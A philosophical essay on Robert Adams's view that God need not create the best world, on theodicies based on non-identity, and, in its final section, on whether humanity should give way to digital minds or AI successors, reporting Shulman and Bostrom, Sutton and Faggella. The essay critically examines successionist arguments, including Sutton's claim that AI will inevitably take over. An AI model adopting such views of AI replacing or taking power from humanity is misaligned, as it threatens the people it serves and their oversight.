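The comparison with Naomi also helps Rowe less than it seems to, because her pupils already exist and need her help. If God makes L instead of B, nobody goes without anything, because *c* and *d*, the splendid creatures in B, never exist. So if the maker of B is better, it must be because he cares more about how good the world is as a whole, rather than because he is kinder to anyone.

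Chris Tucker, a philosopher who defends Adams against some of these charges, argues in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* that going beyond duty requires a sacrifice, which God would not be making here. Kraay replies that volunteers can go beyond duty without suffering or giving up any well-being. Kraay seems to be right, since Naomi may love her Saturdays. And if making B requires no sacrifice from God, God lacks the usual excuse for doing less.

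Adams cannot dismiss step 3 just by repeating that he has set utilitarianism aside. Rowe claims only that the maker of B would be better, whereas an act utilitarian thinks that the maker of L violates a duty. Many people who reject utilitarianism believe that some permissible acts are better than others.

If there is no best world, the same principle implies that a creator can be surpassed whatever it makes, and Rowe concludes that no perfectly good creator could exist. In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder reply with a story about Jove, an omnipotent creator who uses a randomising device to pick one of the worlds that are good enough. They deny that another creator would be better than Jove just because an identical device happened to pick a better world. Adams avoids this problem because he assumes that there is a best world.

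### The virtue of proportion

Wielenberg (2004) makes the kind of claim about character that step 3 needs. He argues in *A morally unsurpassable God must create the best* that appeals to grace do not show that God could make a lesser world. As Kraay summarises his view, a God who made such a world would lack a virtue, the disposition to pursue intrinsically valuable things in proportion to their value. Someone with this disposition would rescue a whole library from a fire before a single book. B is the better world, so a creator with this disposition would favour it.

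Wielenberg replies to Adams's appeal to grace, in a passage that Lougheed quotes, that an act can display one virtue and even go beyond duty while displaying the lack of another. For example, a man might leave his whole fortune to a rude neighbour and nothing to the hospice that nursed his wife. The bequest may be gracious, but it suggests a poor sense of what matters. Adams admits that God could have made B graciously, so God could have shown both grace and a sense of proportion.

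Wielenberg's objection is stronger than Quinn's because he names the good quality that the maker of L lacks. But it is not obvious that this quality is a virtue. A botanist may spend her life on mosses while believing that cancer research is far more important. She values the two in proportion to their importance without pursuing them in that proportion, and few people would call this a fault. Adams's God could likewise know how much better B is than L without making B. Wielenberg could reply that the botanist has one short life and a talent for mosses, whereas God could have made B as easily as L. That difference weakens the comparison, but it does not establish that a perfect being must always pursue more of what it values more.

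The virtue of loving people without comparing them with others may also conflict with the virtue of always pursuing things in proportion to their value, since it is hard to do both. But God could avoid the conflict by comparing only whole worlds, like the choirmaster who is fond of all his singers.

Rowe's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares God to loving parents, who may be ready to love any child they have and still prefer, beforehand, to have a healthy child who will be kind and enjoy music. Similarly, God could love every possible creature graciously and still prefer to create people who will use their freedom well. Adams thinks a gracious God could not choose the best creatures because they are the best, but Rowe denies that this follows from the definition of grace. He thinks grace prevents God only from loving the best creatures more because they are better, and that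 God could choose them for their excellence without doing so.

Rowe seems right about this, and it weakens Adams's case in Section III. But the example of the parents does not show that God *must* prefer the best creatures, since a couple with no preferences about their future child's character and tastes would not be worse parents. Rowe's argument for the stronger claim starts from the premise that grace is neutral between better and worse creatures. Unless God chooses at random, he needs some other reason, and Rowe thinks a perfect being's reason can only be to do what is best.

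### Satisficing or motivated submaximization?

Adams needs to describe a reason for making L that a perfect being could act on. Tucker and Kraay disagree about what kind of reason he has in mind.

In *Can God Satisfice?*, Kraay (2013) reads Adams as relying on *satisficing*, which means choosing something because it is good enough even though something better is available. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the concept in the 1950s for people who lack the information or computing power to find the best option. God lacks neither, so Kraay means a stronger kind of satisficing, in which the agent knows about the better option and still passes it over. He finds an example in Adams's goldfish breeder, who could have bred dogs. On this reading, the three characteristics Adams describes in Section II of his paper partly specify which worlds are good enough.

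Kraay thinks this is a weak defence of God. Philosophers disagree about whether even human beings may satisfice in this way. Michael Slote thinks they may, and appeals partly to moderation, as when someone turns down an afternoon snack because she is content without it. It would be strange to say that God made a much worse world out of moderation when a better one would have required nothing extra.

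Tucker agrees that satisficing is a poor defence, but denies that Adams needs it. He offers these definitions, both for agents who know all their options and how the options rank:

- **Satisficing:** the agent aims, purely for its own sake, at a certain amount of some good that is less than she could get. She chooses an option that is not the best because she knows it achieves this aim.
- **Motivated submaximization:** the agent aims at as much of the good as she can get, but chooses an option that is not the best because of some countervailing consideration.

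Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls his satisficer Suzy and his motivated submaximizer Mary. Suppose each can have dinner at a good restaurant or an excellent one for the same price. Suzy picks the good one because a pleasant evening is all she wants. Mary wants the most enjoyable evening possible, but she also picks the good one because her brother can't manage the stairs at the excellent one. Most people would think Mary's choice makes sense. Suzy's is more puzzling, since she would enjoy the excellent restaurant more and has no reason to avoid it.

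Tucker takes Adams's God to be like Mary. His evidence is Adams's remark in Section II that "other considerations of sufficient weight", such as the desire to create and love a whole group of creatures, may lead even a perfectly good agent to qualify his kindness to someone. Tucker also compares God to someone who does what is best for her family even though she could have done more good for everyone else. He thinks God's special connection with certain people can similarly justify creating less than the best world.

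The evidence is good but limited, because the remark is about how happy God makes each creature. Adams does not say there that God aims at the best world and reluctantly settles for less. The goldfish breeder does not clearly fit either definition, because Adams never tells us what the man was aiming at. Kraay also complains that Tucker clears Adams too easily, by defining satisficing so that the agent must *aim* at less than she could get. None of the accounts of divine satisficing that Kraay had criticised included this requirement, so the two are partly arguing about what "satisficing" means. Whichever definition we use, we still have to ask whether a special connection could justify God in making L.

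### Can God have a special connection with someone who does not exist?

In his 2021 paper, Kraay accepts that special connections often justify human beings in choosing less than the best. But a consideration counts as countervailing only if it justifies the choice. In God's case, it must justify making L so completely that God is still unsurpassably good and rational. Kraay argues that no special connection could do this.

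In a footnote, Tucker anticipates the objection that before creation there is nobody for God to be connected with. He replies that someone might plan her finances to benefit any children she may have more than the children of strangers, and asks why she may not favour her possible children if she may favour her actual ones. Kraay finds this an odd way to defend Adams, given what Adams says about obligations to future generations. But Kraay concedes a referee's point that Tucker could defend partiality towards future children without appealing to relationships.

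Even if that partiality is justified, it may not explain God's choice of whom to create. The woman is saving for whatever children she turns out to have, not using her partiality to decide *which* children to have. Her example suggests that God could favour *a* and *b* once he had decided to create them, but it does not explain why he would create them rather than *c* and *d*.

Kraay then supposes, for the sake of argument, that God can be connected with merely possible people, and asks what could make a connection with some of them special. He considers causation, love and brute preference.

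Perhaps you are justified in leaving your money to your children because you helped to bring them, and not strangers, into existence. But there seems to be a decisive objection to applying this reasoning to God. God would be the creator and sustainer of whoever existed, so causation ties God no more closely to *a* than to *c*.

Kraay appeals to the belief that God loves everyone equally, and extends it to merely possible people such as *c*. He borrows Jeff Jordan's description of such love as wide and flat, though Jordan does not believe that God's love is like this.

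A defender could follow Jordan and deny that God loves everyone equally, but many believers would be unwilling to give up that claim. The defender could instead say that God loves only those who exist at some time. This fits well with Adams's view that no one can treat a merely possible being unkindly, and it may be all that believers mean when they say that God loves everyone equally. But God's love for *a* would then depend on his choosing to create *a*, so it could hardly be his reason for that choice.

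A referee suggested to Kraay that people are not interchangeable, even for someone who loves them equally. A mother who loves her twins equally would not exchange one for a third child whom she would love just as much. So perhaps God can prefer to create *a* even though he loves *c* no less. Kraay replies that God must either have a ground for this preference or have none. Kraay has already rejected causation and love as grounds, which leaves only a preference without a ground.

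Kraay doubts that a perfectly rational being could have a brute preference, one held for no reason, or could rationally let it outweigh the reason to make the better world.

A defender can soften this objection by replying that God would still have a reason to make *a* and *b*, and would lack a reason only for preferring them *to c and d*. People often choose between good things in this way, such as two friends' invitations, without seeming irrational. But Kraay can point out that the invitations may be about equally attractive, whereas God knows that B is better than L.

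Kraay also worries that a connection weighty enough to justify making L might make L the best world, but this is less convincing. Tucker had already warned against assuming that whatever makes a choice better must also make its outcome better. A stronger bond with his daughter would give the father a weightier reason to pay for her piano lessons, but the lessons would still do less good than the malaria charity. This answers Kraay's worry, though it doesn't show that God has such a connection.

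Kraay argues in both papers that even a successful comparison with human beings would not be enough, because an act may be permissible without being perfect, and God has to meet the higher standard. Rowe's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of how the comparison can fail. Rowe agrees with Adams that a couple have no duty to take a drug that would give them a superhuman child, partly because such a child might feel estranged from ordinary people. But God decides what ordinary people will be like, so he could make everyone more gifted without leaving anyone out of place.

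### Does God need an excuse?

On Tucker's reading, God starts out aiming to make the best world and needs a special reason to do anything else. Adams could deny this, since he thinks nothing in God's character requires choosing the best creatures. If God is equally free when he chooses between worlds, he may not need a special connection with *a* and *b*.

Tucker (2021), in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, helps make sense of this by distinguishing two kinds of reason. If God has a *requiring* reason to do something, it would be irrational for him not to do it unless some other consideration weighed against it. A *merely justifying* reason makes an act rational without making the alternatives irrational. If God's reason to give you an ice cream cone is merely justifying, he can do something else instead and needs no excuse for not giving you one.

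Tucker argues that God does satisfice, at least where the well-being of individual creatures is concerned. He holds that God has a requiring reason to give each creature a "fully good" life, one with all the goodness such a creature ought to have. Beyond that point, God's reasons to make the life even better justify doing so but don't require it. Tucker supports this with the example of Singleton, a human being whose whole life contains one unit of pleasure and no pain. That life still seems very bad, which Tucker explains by saying that human beings ought to have more pleasure than that. Einstein, by contrast, could have been a little smarter, but he was not deprived of anything he ought to have had.

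This gives Adams a possible answer to the complaint, left open in Section II, that God could have given *a* 70 instead of 60 without making anyone else worse off. If a life at 60 already has everything that *a*'s life ought to have, God needs no excuse for withholding the other 10. But this answer commits Adams to a higher standard than his own. Singleton's life could satisfy the worthwhile-life condition, since it may be no worse than never existing, yet on Tucker's view God would need a good reason to let anyone live it.

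Mark Murphy goes further and holds that the well-being of creatures *never* gives God a requiring reason. This would excuse God even more completely, but God would also need no excuse for letting creatures suffer. Tucker rejects Murphy's view, and most people would probably agree with him.

Quinn and Rowe could accept everything Tucker says about individual creatures, because their objection is about worlds. Tucker points out that satisficing might be right for the well-being of creatures but wrong for the overall value of the world. To answer Quinn and Rowe, a defender of Adams has to claim that B's greater value is also a merely justifying reason, so that God could make L simply because L is good.

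Kraay would ask whether a choice that is merely rational is good enough for a perfect being. Tucker tries to rule out this question by counting God's act as rational only if it is worthy of such a being. But then the defender has to show that making L is worthy of a perfect being, which Quinn and Rowe deny. Adams's best support probably comes from ordinary cases like the couple who adopt the less clever of two children. We do not think less of them, but they are not supposed to be perfect. Anyone who finds it obvious that a perfect being would always prefer the greater good still has a reason to accept (P), even if Adams is right that making a lesser world wrongs no one.

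## Does the argument excuse a creator for the suffering in our history?

Adams's 1972 paper left open whether a perfectly good God could have made the actual world. He took up that question in 1979, using his own existence as one example. Without the First World War, his parents would probably never have met, and he would never have existed.

### Owing our lives to past evils

Most people could say something similar. Wars and epidemics move people around, and small accidents settle which sperm reaches which egg. The further back we go, the more ancestors we have whose meetings a disaster could have prevented. Adams thinks that almost certainly none of us would have existed without just about the same evils over a large part of history. His argument runs roughly as follows:

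1. If God had prevented the great evils of the past, I would never have existed.
2. My life will have been worth living on the whole.
3. So I would have gained nothing if God had prevented them.
4. If my life is worth living, I have no right that the conditions for my existence not be met.
5. Therefore God did not injure or wrong me by permitting those evils.

Leibniz had used the same reasoning against people who are angry that God did not replace Adam and Eve with better creatures after they sinned. Without that sin there would have been different marriages and different people, so the complainers owe their existence to God's tolerance of it. Adams extends the point to disease, death and earthquakes, which are older than humanity. We can still ask why God does not protect us from them now, but Adams thinks that is a separate question.

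At most, the argument shows that God does not wrong people by permitting evils to which they owe their existence. If it works, God did not wrong Adams by permitting the First World War. But a soldier who died at the Somme already existed when the war began, so he did not owe his existence to it. He may well have a complaint about the Somme, though he has none about the Napoleonic Wars, which ended long before he was born. Adams acknowledges that we are most tempted to think of our ancestors, not ourselves, as the victims of past evils.

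A natural objection is that an omnipotent God did not need a war to produce Adams, because God could have brought his parents together in some gentler way. Adams gives three replies.

Adams first says that God's reasons for creating particular people are presumably connected to God's other plans. If God had prevented the war, those plans would have been different, and Adams sees no reason why God would or should still have created him. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims a right to be created, but it is less effective against someone who says that if God wanted these very people, God should have found a less bloody way to create them.

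Adams denies that he could have existed in a world whose earlier history contained far fewer evils, because he thinks our identity depends on our origins. He doubts that, even if his parents had been the same people, a sperm cell produced in such a different history could have been the same cell and not just one like it.

Vitale defends this reply against Mark Wynn, who suggested that God could have taken the right eggs and sperm from the first human beings, united them by miracle, and done the same in every later generation. Vitale answers that men produce sperm only years after birth, and that by then the atoms in their bodies depend on the environment they have lived in. Wynn could respond that God might steer the same atoms into the same arrangement. Vitale doubts this would be enough, because the atoms that made me up at conception could be arranged the same way again while I am still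 alive, and the result would not be me. That is true, but it does not show that those atoms, arranged that way only once in a more peaceful world, would have been someone else.

Adams therefore needs his remaining reply, which does not depend on whether he could have existed without most past evils. Even if he could have, he doubts that the resulting life would have mattered much to his self-interest.

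### Helen Keller and the self-interest relation

Adams thinks that in caring about ourselves we reasonably care about more than bare identity, including our projects, our friendships, and important features of our history and character. If a possible life contains so little of these things that it should not matter to me that it could have been mine, it bears no *self-interest relation* to my actual life. Vitale makes explicit that a person bears this relation to a possible life, at a given time, to the extent that it should matter to her then that the life could have been hers.

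The main example is Helen Keller. A fever left her blind and deaf at 19 months, and she lived in great misery until a teacher taught her sign language by touch when she was almost seven. She went on to learn several languages, graduate from college and become famous. Adams asks whether the grown woman had any self-interested reason to wish she had kept her sight and hearing. He thinks she had none, even if she would have been happier. Hardly a day of that other life would have resembled any day she actually lived after the fever, and it would have contained very little of what she cared about. Wishing for it would have been very much like wishing she had never existed.

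The relation is weaker the earlier the two lives diverge, at least up to some point in adulthood. Keller and her healthy counterpart shared only a period she could hardly remember. If she had lost her sight at 30, the life she missed would have included the same childhood and friends, and it would have made sense for her to care about losing that life.

The relation also tends to weaken with time. Suppose a violinist crushes her hand at 25. The day before the accident, she has every reason to want the career she has planned. Ten years later, she loves teaching and is married to a man she met in hospital. She may still think life without the accident would have been better, but she would not now give up her husband and pupils for it.

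It does not follow that whoever let the accident happen did nothing wrong. Adams says that an agent's moral perfection depends mainly on what is preferable *before* the action, though he adds that God may be able to love in advance what we can love only in retrospect. He gives hindsight a larger role in explaining gratitude. Believers are supposed to thank God for their lives, but even someone convinced that God acted perfectly might bitterly wish for a better life. If the violinist has good reason to prefer the life she has, her bitterness is groundless.

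Vitale points out that if Keller's parents had somehow known how well her life would go, and had deliberately infected her for that reason, her later contentment would not justify what they did. People have to come to terms with what has happened to them to stay sane, so someone's eventual acceptance of a harm is poor evidence that she would have agreed to it. The self-interest relation also does not make Keller's five years of childhood misery less bad for the child who went through them.

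### Is it fair to let the policy continue?

For evils that befall us in adulthood, Adams relies mostly on an argument about fairness. He imagines a society in which only a minority want to be parents, and they will have enough children to maintain the population only if everyone helps to pay for them. The current members would be better off, on average, if they let the society die out gradually. But the policy of sharing this cost is several generations old, and no current member would have existed without it. Adams thinks this is a reason to believe it is not unfair to make them bear the same burden that others once bore for them.

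Our ancestors suffered evils as great as ours, and we exist because God did not prevent those evils. Adams argues that fairness hardly seems to require God to change this policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient for us. For this argument to work, he says, the evils must be necessary for a good end, and what we have already received must be an instance of that end, not a lucky side effect. He thinks God's policy can meet these conditions because creating people like us is presumably one of its aims.

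A woman born into slavery, whose parents met on the plantation, is a harder case than taxation. She owes her existence to slavery, but it is plainly unfair to keep her enslaved. Adams can say that the planter wants profit and does not care whether people like her exist. But the planter's treatment of her would be no fairer if he did care and kept the system going partly so that more such people would be born. Adams says that even the best end does not excuse injustice to individuals, so his fairness argument seems to work only for burdens that would not otherwise be a serious injustice.

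### Must every life be worth living?

The argument from origins, like the one from 1972, works only for people whose lives are worth living. Adams therefore assumes that every created person will, in the end, have a life worth living, unless they bring a worse one on themselves by freely doing something proportionately wrong. He thinks this is unlikely to be true unless at least some of us live on after death, because some lives are so unhappy before it. He sees nothing improper in appealing to an afterlife, because believers normally accept one already and it is one of the main parts of their faith's response to evil.

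Adams also denies that his argument is a complete theodicy. Showing that God has not been unfair to us does not explain why God permits evil at all. To explain that, the theist has to believe that permitting evil was necessary for great enough goods, though these need not add up to the best possible state of affairs. Adams suggests that the existence of creatures like us may be one of these goods. He thinks we cannot settle by studying history whether the goods justify the evils, and that anyone who concludes that they do must rely on faith, probably faith about how things will end.

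Adams thinks atheists have a version of the problem too. Anyone who loves another person is glad that this person exists, and the person would not exist if many horrors had not happened. He recommends ambivalence, because it would be callous to let gladness drown out sorrow and outrage, but without any gladness little love would be left.

Grover argues that the reliance on an afterlife conflicts with the self-interest relation. He accepts much of what Adams says about origins, and notes that his own maternal grandparents would almost certainly not have met without the same war. He thinks our world probably meets the happiness condition, on which no creature would have been happier in another world. He doubts that it meets the worthwhile-life condition, because some people live short, stunted lives full of pain. To believe that it meets both, we have to say two things about self-concern that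 do not fit together easily:

- If I should care only about lives much like my present one, I have no complaint about missing a very different and better life. But then a very different existence after death cannot make up for a wretched life on earth.
- If I should care about very different lives, heaven may redeem a wretched life. But then I can also complain that God did not give me one of the better lives I could have had.

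Grover admits that this dilemma is overstated. Some theodicies treat life after death as a further stage in a person's growth, not merely as compensation. Adams can also point out that an afterlife continues my actual life, whereas the lives he says I should not care about would replace most of it. A refugee who builds a happy life in a new country has changed nearly everything, but she remembers her old life and may finish what she began in it.

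That reply works best for people who have had time to form attachments. An infant who dies in agony at two weeks has no projects or friendships for heaven to continue. If we say that heaven is still good for this infant, it is hard to see why a healthy childhood on earth would not have been good for the infant too. Adults raise a different difficulty. At 25, the violinist had reason to want the life she lost, so she does not meet the happiness condition when we judge from that time. Adams accepts this, which is why he needs the argument about fairness.

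Grover concludes that nobody can use the claim that ours is an Adams world as an independent step in defending God, because to believe that every life is worth living, we must already have a theological account that makes sense of the worst evils. This seems right, and it fits Adams's admission that his theodicy is incomplete.

### Vitale's four families

Vitale tries to turn Adams's suggestions into a complete theodicy. He concentrates on what the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, Robert Adams's wife, called *horrendous evils*. These are evils so bad that a person's doing or suffering them gives us reason to doubt whether that person's life can be a great good to them on the whole. Examples include torture, slow starvation, and accidentally killing one's own child.

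To find out what could justify such evils, he compares four sets of parents:

| What the parents do | Why | Vitale's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** years of horrendous suffering by choosing surgery that will enhance their child | To improve a life that would have been good anyway | Wrong |
| **Permit** the same suffering by withholding a pill after their child catches the enhancement at school | The same | Wrong |
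| **Risk** horrendous suffering by choosing an excellent boarding school with a record of bullying and suicide | To give their child better opportunities than a safe, average school would | Permissible if the risk is acceptable |
| **Permit** the torture of one of their children by not flipping a switch | To prevent even worse torture of one of their children | Permissible |

In the surgery case, the child will almost certainly judge as an adult that the surgery was worth it. Vitale still thinks the parents wrong the child, because horrendous harm needs a stronger justification than a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not prevent a greater harm. The boarding-school parents may take the risk if the odds are good for the child, if they accept responsibility for what goes wrong, and if they have no reason to assume the child would object.

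These verdicts count against several well-known theodicies. John Hick, for example, argued that God made a world of pain and danger so that human souls could mature in it. Vitale thinks this puts God in the position of the parents who choose surgery. So he looks for a good that is neither a benefit to someone nor the prevention of harm, and finds it in the people themselves. His Non-Identity Theodicy makes three claims:

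- Those who come to exist could not have existed without God's policy of permitting evil.
- God offers each of them a life that is a great good to them on the whole.
- God creates and sustains the universe out of a desire to love them.

### Love for particular people

Vitale compares God's motive to his feelings for his own son, whom he would not exchange for a genetically enhanced baby who would suffer less and achieve more. Most parents feel this way about a child they already have. Before creation, God has nobody to be attached to in this way, so Vitale specifies that God is moved by a desire to love certain people and not by an existing love for them.

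This motive is meant to answer the charge that choosing a world with so much suffering over a better one is irrational, like choosing an expensive mortgage over a cheap one. Vitale replies that the better world would not have been better for anyone who actually exists, and that people who love each other may sensibly prefer being worse off together to being better off apart. God could make this choice and still feel regret, just as Vitale can be glad that his parents exist and still regret that their existence depended on the First World War.

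If we use up the earth's resources, different people will exist as a result. Vitale says we could not excuse ourselves in the same way, because we know nothing about those people, are not acting out of love for them, and cannot guarantee that their lives will turn out well.

If human beings are souls that God could have placed in any world, the first of Vitale's claims is false. Vitale would then fall back on the self-interest relation, but he concedes that it may not justify horrendous harm. The final generation also poses a difficulty, because once God has created the last person, further evil cannot help bring anyone else into existence. Vitale suggests that evil may then largely cease, that there may be no last generation, or that changing the system suddenly might hurt people who are used to it.

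Some evils seem to have no effect on who is born. A hermit might kill another hermit and then himself, or a fawn might burn to death unseen in a forest fire. Vitale answers that even tiny changes in the movement of matter grow over time until they affect who conceives with whom and when. This is plausible, but moving a few leaves would also have changed who came to exist, so the fawn's pain is necessary only if God wanted exactly the people who followed from it.

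To choose exactly those people, God would have to control history completely or know in advance what every possible person would freely do. For believers who deny both, Vitale offers a second version, in which God wants to love beings of our *type*, as a couple may want a child without knowing which child they will have. He argues that our psychology, biological ancestry and the story of our species would all be radically different in a world without horrors. But this explains at most why our world is prone to horrors, not why it contains as many as it does. Human beings would surely have been the same type of being if the Black Death had killed half as many people.

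Both versions are hardest to defend when a horror strikes someone who already exists. That person would still exist if God prevented the horror, so the people whose existence depends on it are mostly others, born later. Suppose a couple could have a second child only by letting their first endure years of torture. Hardly anyone would think the second child's life justified this, however much the couple wanted to love them both. Here Vitale relies on Adams's point about fairness and on God's power to make the first child's life a great good in the end.

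Vitale also extends his defence of ordinary parents to God. He argues that if it is permissible for them to have children who are certain to suffer and die, we have even more reason to think it permissible for God to create us, since God can offer us eternal life. But ordinary parents only risk the worst evils and would stop them if they could. Vitale himself says that God knows too much and can do too much to be merely risking them.

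## Should humans give way to better-off beings?

In his 1979 paper, Adams also asks what sort of future human beings should aim for. He says he would "quite strongly prefer" the survival of the human race to its replacement by a more excellent species, and he does not think this preference reflects badly on him. Some philosophers and AI researchers now argue that machines could have far better lives than ours, and a few of these thinkers want humans to give way to such machines.

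Killing people to make room for happier beings would wrong the people killed, on Adams's view and on almost any other. But suppose everyone now alive has a long and comfortable life, people have fewer and fewer children, and happier beings gradually replace humanity. Adams's reasoning then seems to help those who favour replacement. If nobody can wrong a merely possible being, we do not wrong the humans who would otherwise have been born. But we also would not wrong the happier beings by never creating them. So neither side can argue that the other's choice wrongs those who are never born, and each needs another kind of reason.

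### The total view

Total utilitarians hold that we should maximize total welfare, and that creating a happy being adds to the total just as making an existing one happier does. If the earth could support either ten billion humans with a lifetime happiness of 50 each or ten billion other beings with 80 each, choosing the other beings would produce 300 billion more units of happiness. On this view, the fact that humans were here first would matter only if replacing them made people unhappy or used up resources.

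The Australian philosopher Peter Singer discussed this kind of replacement in *Practical Ethics* (1979). If a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has had a pleasant life and raises another whose life is equally pleasant, total welfare stays the same. Singer accepted that animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time are replaceable in this way. He was then a preference utilitarian, someone who measures welfare by how far beings get what they want, and he thought self-conscious beings were different because killing them would frustrate their hopes for their own future.

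This is a reason not to kill people, but it hardly counts against a peaceful ending in which everyone lives out a full life. Many people also want humanity to continue, and a preference utilitarian has to count that wish. But the new beings could have equally strong wishes, and they could be far more numerous. Singer later became a hedonistic utilitarian, for whom only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended that view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). The title comes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. *Science and Speciesism* quotes him as saying that one individual's good is no more important than another's from this point of view.

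Critics complain that the total view treats individuals as containers for welfare, which we may exchange for bigger ones. Total utilitarians can reply that they value welfare because it is good for whoever has it. That seems a fair answer about people who exist, but it doesn't explain why we should create extra individuals for welfare to be good for.

### Why digital minds might do better

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious AI systems could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom give nine reasons to think engineers could eventually build something similar.

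Digital minds would be quick to copy and would need few resources to run. Given enough hardware, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as ours does in centuries. They would not need houses or suffer from disease and ageing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life for the same energy.

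Digital minds could also live faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands, or perhaps millions, of times faster than we do and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. The extra speed adds less to total welfare than it seems to, because running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware. But it means that an existing digital mind could benefit enormously from extra resources, which matters even to someone who cares only about existing beings.

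Digital minds might also have more pleasant lives. Evolution shaped our pleasures and pains to make us reproduce, not to make us happy, and boredom soon dulls most of our pleasures. Our worst pains may also be more intense than our greatest pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could give digital minds more frequent pleasures than ours, and perhaps more intense ones than any human brain can have.

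The remaining reasons depend more on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, designers could make minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as that someone press a particular red button at least once. They might also make minds with superhumanly strong desires, though the strength of desires is hard to compare between individuals. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves, digital minds could have more of each. It would also be a surprising coincidence if minds of exactly human size got the most welfare out of a given amount of resources.

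Some of these reasons are more persuasive than others. Few people would think a world full of contented button-watchers better than ours. But only one or two of the reasons need to succeed, and the argument from the cost of living seems hard to resist if digital minds can be conscious, as Shulman and Bostrom assume.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it responds to conflates two possibilities. A single digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many ordinary digital minds might have stronger claims when we add them up. The distinction matters to anyone who doubts that small benefits to many people can outweigh a great loss to one. It matters less when each digital mind's life is at stake, because the benefit to each would then not be small.

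A total utilitarian who accepts the argument has no reason to stop at giving digital minds a generous share of resources. Suppose a unit of resources produces *h* units of welfare when we spend it on humans and *d* units when we spend it on digital minds. If *d* is always greater than *h*, however slightly, the total is greatest when humans get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on a simple utilitarian view, once such minds exist, we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. They do not recommend this.

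### AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, thinks AI will succeed us whether or not we approve. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
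3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they should. He accepts that some kinds of succession would be bad, so he needs a reason other than inevitability to welcome the one he predicts.

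Sutton takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. He says dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing intelligent machines. He thinks we should be proud to bring about this last stage. He also says we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

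The comparison with children explains why we might be glad that AI systems do well, but not why we should give way to them, since parents who are proud of a gifted daughter do not expect her brothers to disappear. Patel objected that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, but we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thought we should at least try to give AI systems good values, as we do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values we can all agree on, but he said that change should be voluntary. That condition would be hard to meet if most people do not want a successor.

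Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more openly in favour of replacement. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine.

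Faggella seems to care about more than the sum of happiness. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe something similar, says Faggella values "potentia", which Shapiro understands as roughly the spark of life. In Shapiro's account, Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The British astronomer Martin Rees also sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The title of Faggella's interview with him, *Martin Rees*, includes the condition that we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

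That condition is a serious obstacle in practice. If we handed the world to machines that behaved as if they were blissful but felt nothing, what Faggella values would be lost, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Even someone who accepts Faggella's whole account of value has a strong reason to keep humans around until we know much more about consciousness.

People who expect something beyond humanity want different things. In October 2026 Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. In another article, Torres points out that many technologists reject this idea but hope to be the successors themselves by becoming posthuman, for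 example by uploading their minds to computers.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that such ideas spread because they comfort people who both build AI and fear it. These people can relieve the strain by believing that their work puts them on the right side of history. The explanation may well be true of some of them, but a comforting belief can still be correct. Faggella could reply that evolution gave us our fondness for our own species.

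### What Adams wants to keep

Adams prefers human beings to the replacement in his example, even though the replacement would be more excellent than we are. He reasons that a good person makes significant sacrifices for what they love, and not only for what is best. Sometimes they also impose sacrifices on other people, where they have a right to.

Adams applies the same reasoning to cultures and political liberties. Someone may want Welsh culture to survive while knowing that something more excellent could grow with the space and resources it takes up. Someone may also be willing to die for civil liberties without believing that free people are happier, or even that liberty is objectively better than what a less free society could achieve. For him, it is enough that the society they are fighting for is good and worth loving.

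Adams gives the example of a society that taxes everyone to raise enough children to keep itself going. Its members would gain, on average, from letting it die out, so someone who counts only gains and losses to individuals should let it end. Adams thinks its members might still be justified in keeping it going, because its survival is a desirable goal for the society itself.

Adams differs from people who would resist replacement with the slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version of that view, we have no duty to create happier beings and should not do so if it would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that the view would also leave us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Adams avoids this objection because he thinks we should conserve fuel out of concern for the kind of society that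 will exist.

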